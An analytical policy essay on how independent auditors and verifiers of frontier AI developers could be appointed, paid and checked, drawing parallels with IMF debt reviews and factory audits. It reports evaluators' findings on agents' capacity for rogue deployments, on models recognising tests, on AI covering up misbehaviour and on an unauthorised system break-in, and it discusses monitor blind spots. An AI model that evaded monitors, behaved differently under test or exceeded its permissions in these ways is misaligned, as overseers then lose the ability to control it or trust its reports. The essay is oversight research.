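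| Who sees the findings? | The developer | The public, with redactions | Federal officials see verifiers' reports |
| What can follow from a bad finding? | Nothing automatic | Fines for violations | Fines for violations; suspension if catastrophe is imminent |

### How much can an auditor vouch for?

Two companies could both publish an "independent audit" even if one auditor read a few documents and the other searched its client's systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

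Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier developers, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. At level 1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they have more access to internal information, rely less on the company's word, and look at risks across the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

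The levels would help readers most when a company is hiding something. A level 1 auditor might miss a serious incident that the company left out of its documents, much as the IMF missed Senegal's hidden debts. If the report was labeled "level 1", readers would at least know that the auditor hadn't ruled out such an omission.

Brundage and colleagues would also have each audit report list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them stops being true, because a company might change a model or its safeguards within weeks of an audit. If an Illinois auditor finished a yearly audit in March and the company replaced its monitoring system in May, the findings could be out of date, but readers could still rely on them until the following spring unless someone withdrew them.

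To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. They would also impose waiting periods on staff who move between auditors and industry in either direction. California has adopted a waiting period only for people who leave a company to audit it. To enforce standards, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Politicians would be further removed from decisions about individual licences than under the federal bill.

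Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could benefit from its proposals, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company. But the proposals would also expose auditors to more scrutiny than they face now.

### Should developers choose among licensed verifiers?

Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the case for private verifiers to Gillian Hadfield, who proposed "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, who prefers the term "private governance". They argue that officials understand advanced AI less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They therefore want the state to set the outcomes and license private organisations that compete to check whether companies achieve them. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a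 company in court without fully protecting it.

Fathom, which turned Ball's version into model legislation, argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods and lose their licences if their work proved unreliable. This is a good argument for letting verifiers develop their own tests, since tests designed for chatbots don't assess agents well.

The Institute for Law and AI objects that verifiers would compete for the approval of the companies they judge. A licence sets a minimum standard, but a developer that wants an easy pass can choose the verifier closest to that minimum. Suppose five licensed verifiers catch 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 95% of serious flaws. If every developer picks the most lenient, 40% of serious flaws go undetected. If the government assigns verifiers at random, 22% go undetected on average. When developers choose, the stricter verifiers would also lose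 business and might lower their standards to survive, as rating agencies seem to have done.

Some developers would choose a strict verifier because they want to find flaws or because their customers insist on it. But the developers that care least about safety are the most likely to choose a lenient verifier, and their models most need strict verification.

The threat of losing a licence could make up for this if it were strong enough. Suppose a verifier can keep a $20 million client by overlooking a weakness, and its licence is worth $200 million. The threat deters the verifier only if the chance of losing the licence is above 10%. If the weakness comes to light only through a disaster with a 1% chance of happening, the threat is far too weak. But if officials recheck a quarter of verified companies and find 60% of overlooked weaknesses, the chance rises to 15%. Competition among verifiers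 would therefore work only with something like Gujarat's back-checks, and the government would need enough expertise to run them or hire someone who could.

Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large AI developers and safety advocates favour outside auditing. The two groups may still disagree about whether developers should pick the auditor.

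### Would insurers be stricter?

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, which pays people the developer harms. A developer could still look for the most lenient insurer, but an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money paying the claims.

Suppose a developer needs $1 billion of cover and has a 2% chance each year of causing a loss that size. The insurer would pay out $20 million a year on average. If it carelessly puts the chance at 1% and charges $10 million, it loses $10 million a year on average, whereas an auditor who makes the same mistake keeps the full fee. The insurer therefore has a reason to send in its own experts and to charge less when the developer fixes a problem.

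But when losses are rare, the mistake may not show for a long time. If the chance of a claim is 2% each year, the chance of no claim in ten years is 82%. The careless insurer would probably look successful for a decade, and it would take business from more careful competitors. Its managers may have collected their bonuses and left before the first claim arrives.

A very large loss is a bigger problem, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $100 million a year. An insurer with $5 billion of capital would go bankrupt and leave the other $95 billion unpaid. Its own expected loss is therefore only $5 million a year, so it has a reason to worry about just a twentieth of the harm. A legal limit on the cover would reduce that share further, and no insurer would pay anything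 after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts and markets it depends on.

Insurers usually cope with large losses by spreading them over many customers who are unlikely to have accidents at the same time. That is hard with AI, because a thousand hospitals may use the same model, and a single flaw could harm patients in all of them on the same day. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to settle insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that at least some insurers would rather exclude these risks than price them.

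An insurer also cares about what a court will make it pay, which may be much less than the harm done. If victims can't prove which model caused their loss, the insurer pays nothing. The insurer may also keep its findings private, so the public would have to infer the risk from the premium, if that is published.

Insurance therefore looks more useful for moderate, fairly common harms, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers. An insurer could learn from these claims and press developers to prevent more of them. Some of the same weaknesses may lead to much larger disasters, so fixing them would give some protection against those too. But the developers' audits in Illinois concern incidents with at least 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and an insurer can't replace an assessor for the worst of these. The government could promise to cover losses above a certain amount,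 which would protect victims but give the insurer no extra reason to be careful.

### Paying auditors from a common pool

With a pool, developers would still fund audits, but no developer would pay its own auditor directly. Illinois already requires large developers to each pay a share of the state agency's administrative costs, according to Morrison Foerster. The state could collect audit fees in the same way and pay the auditors itself.

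Suppose ten developers each need an audit costing $3 million. If the state collected the $30 million in proportion to revenue, a company with 40% of the combined revenue would pay $12 million, four times the cost of its own audit. It would have a strong reason to lobby for smaller audits. Charging each company for its own audit would avoid this, as long as the state decided how much work the audit required.

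The state, or a body like the proposed auditor of auditors, would also have to assign auditors to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Assigning auditors would be harder in AI, because there are few qualified ones and a developer could reasonably refuse one that also advises its main rival. The rules could let a company reject an auditor for a specific conflict of interest but not for the auditor's past findings.

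A smaller fund could start without a new law. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public studies of how good the audits and auditors are. Developers would still hire their own auditors, but a researcher paid from the fund could repeat part of an audit and publish any differences. The researcher would need the same internal evidence, which the developer could refuse to share unless a law required it.

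## Which designs carry over from debt review to AI?

Paying AI auditors from a common pool would change the holder of only one of the six powers over an assessment. The table shows who holds each power in the IMF's debt analysis, at the Health Effects Institute (HEI) and in the arrangements for embedded AI evaluators.

| Power | IMF debt analysis | HEI | Embedded AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
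| Appointing the assessor | Nobody appoints one for each case; IMF and World Bank staff do the work | The EPA and industry approve a board, which picks the scientists | The developer |
| Paying it | The two institutions' own budgets | The EPA and industry, traditionally about half each | Donors in METR's case, the developer in Accenture's |
| Setting the criteria | The two institutions' boards, on proposals from staff | HEI's scientists, after consulting sponsors about which questions to study | Mostly the developer, though evaluators choose many of their own tests |
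| Granting access | The debtor government | Whoever owns the data, unless HEI collects its own | The developer |
| Controlling publication | The institutions, with the government's consent | HEI, which publishes all results | The evaluator, subject to redactions; some need the developer's approval |
| Deciding what follows | The IMF's board and the creditors | Regulators | The developer |

Developers hold or share five of the six powers over their embedded evaluators, and some also hold the sixth, which is paying them. METR accepts no fee, but Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture could therefore lose far more than the fee if its evaluators upset Anthropic.

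### Banks, company accounts and debt

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with bank examiners. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports the company's argument that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, and its admission that the parallel is imperfect. The argument supports giving assessors inside access, but an AI developer, unlike a bank, can refuse its examiners.

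Brundage and colleagues draw on company audits, in which auditors read confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. This approach suits forecasts less well than factual claims, such as whether a developer ran the tests it says it ran. Auditors mostly check what happened last year, while someone who says that a model is safe to release is predicting what it will do. Sovereign debt review, which neither proposal is based on, is closer in this respect, because the IMF also has to make a disputed prediction using evidence that comes largely from the party being assessed.

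### Pressure from the other side

Much of the pressure on debt assessors comes from lenders, some of whom sit on the IMF's board, whereas in AI it comes from the party being assessed. The reform that debt campaigners most want, having someone other than a creditor do the analysis, therefore does little for AI, where the evaluators aren't creditors. Gujarat's factory audits are a better guide, because there too the assessed party chose and paid the assessor.

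The direction of the pressure on assessors is also more predictable in AI. The IMF may lean towards "sustainable" before it lends and "unsustainable" afterwards, but a developer nearly always wants to hear that its model is safe, so readers know to discount the reassuring findings in a report.

In its report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't have made them highly robust against countermeasures. METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected the process. It let the companies withdraw silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These concessions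 give readers little reason to doubt that the agents could plausibly have started rogue deployments, but some reason to be careful with the conclusion that the deployments wouldn't have been highly robust.

### The people who aren't at the table

Neither HEI's method of appointment nor the three-member panel would work in its usual form for the risk of an escaped AI agent or an engineered disease. A debtor and its creditors can each send a lawyer to a negotiation, but most of the people whom such an agent or disease would harm don't yet know they would be affected, so they can't approve a board, name an arbitrator or pay half the costs.

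Companies that AI agents have already attacked could represent some of the public. CNA reported in October that Anthropic was in talks with Hugging Face about outside evaluation. Hugging Face has experienced such an attack, by OpenAI's agents rather than Anthropic's. But Anthropic would still be choosing who represented the public.

A complaints procedure would need less organisation. Henning describes a proposal by the legal scholars Daniel Bradlow, Rosa Lastra and Stephen Park for the IMF to investigate complaints from people who say that mistakes in its debt analyses harmed them. An AI assessor could likewise investigate complaints from companies that find a developer's agents in their systems. Outsiders could then start an investigation without a seat on anyone's board, but a complaint comes too late if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

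### Thresholds without past disasters

The debt framework's designers had decades of crises from which to estimate their thresholds. Researchers can also use that record to test how much complexity the framework needs. Henning reports that World Bank economists predicted debt distress about as well as the full framework did, using only three variables: the strength of a country's institutions, its reserves relative to imports, and its external debt service relative to exports.

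Severe AI harms have no comparable record, and a short period without any is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose five developers have each worked for four years without causing a catastrophe. If the true risk were 14% per developer per year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophes in that time. An assessor can't derive a threshold for catastrophe from such data, so this part of the IMF's method doesn't carry over.

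It could still work for smaller events that happen often, such as agents exceeding their permissions or monitors missing a planted attack. Even these are harder to measure than debt. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that testing a group of interacting agents instead of a single model adds many more sources of variation to the results.

### Verdicts that release nothing

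A verdict that a country's debt is sustainable can release billions of dollars, but most verdicts on AI have no automatic consequence. According to Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 (a general method of getting past its safeguards). OpenAI was not obliged to delay the model's launch until the institute had confirmed the fix.

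The lack of consequences has the advantage of reducing pressure on the assessor. IMF management kept asking for new forecasts on Argentina because a loan depended on them, and an AI assessor whose verdict releases no money faces less of that pressure. If governments or customers start to act on AI verdicts, developers will have more reason to influence those verdicts, so the assessor would need stronger protection.

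### Secrets, and models that keep changing

Anyone can open a published debt spreadsheet and change the growth rate, but an AI developer can't publish a model's internals in the same way without helping competitors and perhaps attackers, so outsiders have to trust the few people who have seen the evidence.

Even a few assessors can be a security risk. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it tries to share the information after an internal review when the stakes justify it. METR's team inside Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This separation protects secrets but makes it harder for an assessor to notice that two developers have the same problem.

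AI assessments also go out of date faster than debt reviews, because new AI models come out faster than a country's debts and institutions usually change. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. By then, METR had already published its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

On the other hand, an assessor can run the same version of a model a thousand times under different conditions, while nobody can rerun Greece's last decade with a smaller budget surplus. Evidence about some AI claims also arrives within days. If a developer says its monitors catch 90% of attacks, a second team can check the figure the following week. The state could therefore pay assessors for accuracy on such claims much more easily than on ten-year debt forecasts.

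### A model can recognise the inspector

Senegal's former government hid debts from the IMF. An AI developer could similarly hide records from its assessor, but the model itself may also mislead the assessor by behaving differently when tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all the models it tested could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real use when prompted to do so. This doesn't show that they make the distinction without prompting or act on it, but AISI treats it as an important limitation of its work, which also found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research.

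Unannounced visits worked in Gujarat because a factory couldn't clean up before an engineer arrived. But an unannounced test of a model may still look like a test, so an assessor should, where possible, examine records of ordinary work the model has already finished.

### Publishing assumptions and separating out judgment

An assessor can publish many of its assumptions without revealing a model's design. These include which models and dates the assessor covered, what it counted as misbehaviour, and how often it thinks the monitors fail. Readers could then recalculate the conclusion with a higher failure rate.

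When evidence has to stay secret, an outside assessor can at least judge the redactions. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, and its review discussed both Anthropic's case and the redactions. After Anthropic revised the report, METR published a second review that listed how it differed from the first, so readers could see where METR's opinion had changed.

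Keeping measurements separate from judgment is also useful, even without an equivalent of the IMF's statistical model. METR's report on the four developers presents six key facts first and its assessment of the risk afterwards, so a reader can accept the facts and still reject the assessment.

Lang and Presbitero could look for favouritism in debt ratings because they had both the mechanical result and the final rating for each country. A researcher could likewise ask whether AI assessors are more generous to developers that offer them more access, when the measurements are the same. But if assessors judged four developers twice a year, they would need about 47 years to produce as many cases as Lang and Presbitero had.

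### A second opinion

Parallel analyses have had little influence on debt outside the euro area, even though some of the institutions that produce them also lend. Henning reports that private investors generally accept a single analysis from the IMF, despite their complaints, because creditors need an agreed figure before they can divide the losses.

Parallel analyses may be more useful in AI than in debt, because AI assessors don't have to agree on how much anyone will lose. If one evaluator finds a dangerous flaw and another doesn't, the developer can investigate the flaw without first deciding which evaluator is better.

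How much a second team of evaluators helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If two teams each miss 30% of serious flaws independently, 9% will get past both. If half of each team's misses come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because both use the same AI model to read transcripts, about 18% will get past both.

A second assessor may not need the developer's consent to evaluate a released model. METR has evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement. But AI agents working on a developer's own computers leave no public trace, so a second team would need the same access as the first, and the developer would have to trust more people with its secrets.

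### Joint funding and random assignment

HEI works because the EPA and the carmakers have opposing interests and can both pay. In AI, the developers' obvious opponent would be a government agency. But NPR reported that the September accord between the White House and six companies signalled no regulation for now, so a federal agency might not push very hard against the developers' interests. Rival developers could fund an assessor together, but they would all benefit from a lenient one. HEI's form of joint funding therefore doesn't carry over yet. A pool with fixed charges could still carry over, because it doesn't need opposed funders as long as somebody other than the developers appoints the assessors.

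Random assignment suits AI better, since it stops the assessed party from choosing its assessor. But it is harder to use than it was in Gujarat, where one competent engineer could replace another. A biosecurity group can't take over a study of a model's internal signals, and any new team will need weeks to learn a company's systems. The state could draw assessors at random within each speciality and keep them in place for several rounds. However, if only two groups were qualified and one did business with the developer, the state would have only one group to choose from.

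Back-checks are easier for AI than they were in Gujarat, where engineers measured a chimney days after the auditor had and the smoke might have changed in between. A second team reviewing an AI can read the same transcripts as the first, so any disagreement comes from how the teams read them.

### Tying the verdict to a decision

The IMF's lending rule gives its verdict force, but obeying the rule in the Greek case would have been extremely costly, so the board wrote an exception. A rule that barred a developer from releasing its main product after a bad assessment would face similar pressure. Smaller consequences are more believable. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. A developer that failed would lose a contract rather than its whole business, and officials could enforce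 the rule by buying from someone else.

Inside a company, an assessor's verdict could limit what AI agents may do. If the assessor finds a gap in the monitoring, for example, a rule could require agents to get human approval for certain actions until the developer fixes the gap. This design carries over if the developer, a customer or a government commits to the consequence before anyone knows the verdict.

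### Testing one claim: no attempted subversion

OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research assess the claim "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use". This claim is a good test of the designs because one genuine attempt would refute it, but finding no attempts may only mean that nobody noticed them.

The assessor would have to define the claim before seeing any records. It would name the models, dates and kinds of work covered, and publish examples of what counts as an attempt. If an agent switched off an alert because it had misread an instruction, the assessor would put the incident in a separate class of unclear incidents, which it would count and describe. Otherwise the verdict could depend on how someone labeled a few unclear incidents.

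A body outside the developer would draw the assessor at random from the qualified groups without conflicts of interest. The assessor would serve for three rounds and receive a fixed fee from a common pool, so the developer couldn't punish the assessor for the first report by cancelling the second. A second team from another organisation would do back-checks.

An assessor would first need to check whether the records are complete. When Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI agents and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and a count like this can be wrong even when a company hides nothing.

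To catch such gaps, the assessor could compare the developer's list of sessions with a record its safety staff don't compile, such as bills for computing time. If the listed sessions account for 900,000 hours and the company paid for a million, a tenth of the computing time is unexplained. METR has also warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and it wants developers to protect the tools that record their systems' actions as security-critical infrastructure.

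Suppose the models ran 2 million sessions in three months and the monitors flagged 2,000 of them. People can read all the flagged sessions, but these don't show what the monitors missed. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promises Apollo "monitoring systems and flagged behaviors" for the first stage of Apollo's work. To check this claim, an assessor would also need the unflagged sessions.

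Reading a sample of the unflagged sessions by hand wouldn't be enough. If ten unflagged sessions contain an attempt, a random sample of 5,000 has about a 2.5% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the team would have to read around 520,000. Only AI readers could get through that many, and they make mistakes.

The design therefore measures how often the search fails. The second team writes 100 realistic subversion attempts and hides them in the first team's copy of the records. If the first team finds 90, its true detection rate for attempts of this kind is probably between 82% and 95%. The second team also rereads a random fifth of the sessions that the first team judged by hand. Since the real sessions are already over, the models in them can't change their behaviour for the assessor. The AI reader might overlook misconduct by a copy of itself, so it should be a different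 model from the one being assessed. It should run on the developer's own computers to keep the transcripts from leaking.

A clean result would be strong evidence if the planted attempts resembled real ones. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the records contain one real attempt. If the search finds 90% of such attempts, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4%. If real attempts are subtler than the planted ones and the search finds only half of them, it lowers the chance to about 18%. The assessor should state the assumption that planted attempts resemble real ones next to the result, because readers who doubt it will reach a different conclusion.

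The published report would first give the measurements: the sessions covered, the unexplained computing time, the planted attempts found and the number of unclear incidents. The assessor would then conclude that the claim was false, that a search with a stated detection rate had not disproved it, or that the evidence was insufficient.

The developer would agree in advance that its agents would lose permission to do certain things, such as change the monitoring code without human approval, if the claim proved false. The same restriction would have to apply if the evidence was insufficient. Otherwise, a developer that feared a bad result would do best to withhold the records. A developer with an honest reason for secrecy would face the restriction too, but it could end it by finding a secure way to show the assessor the missing evidence.

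The verdict would lapse when the company introduced a new model or replaced its monitors. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend periodic deep assessments, reviews after major changes and automated monitoring in between.

### What the developer would still control

Unless the law requires all of this, the developer has to agree to it and can later withdraw. In METR's exercise with four developers, any company could have left without the public knowing. Announcing the participants at the start would make an exit visible, though it might discourage some companies from joining.

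The assessor would also depend on the developer's records and could not review sessions the developer had never recorded. Computing bills would be a useful independent check if the developer rented its computers from another company that confirmed the figures. If the developer owned its data centres, it would supply both the session records and the computing figures, so the check would not be independent.

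The developer would also apply the restrictions to its own agents. The assessor could confirm them by trying to use the forbidden permissions, but only if it still had access after delivering an unwelcome verdict. A contract for three rounds makes continued access more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because a rich company may prefer to break the contract and pay compensation.

Illinois law will remove part of this dependence in 2028 by giving auditors a right to the evidence they reasonably need. If a developer promised a search like this one in its published safety framework, an auditor could check whether it had kept the promise. But the developer writes the framework, so it can leave the promise out.
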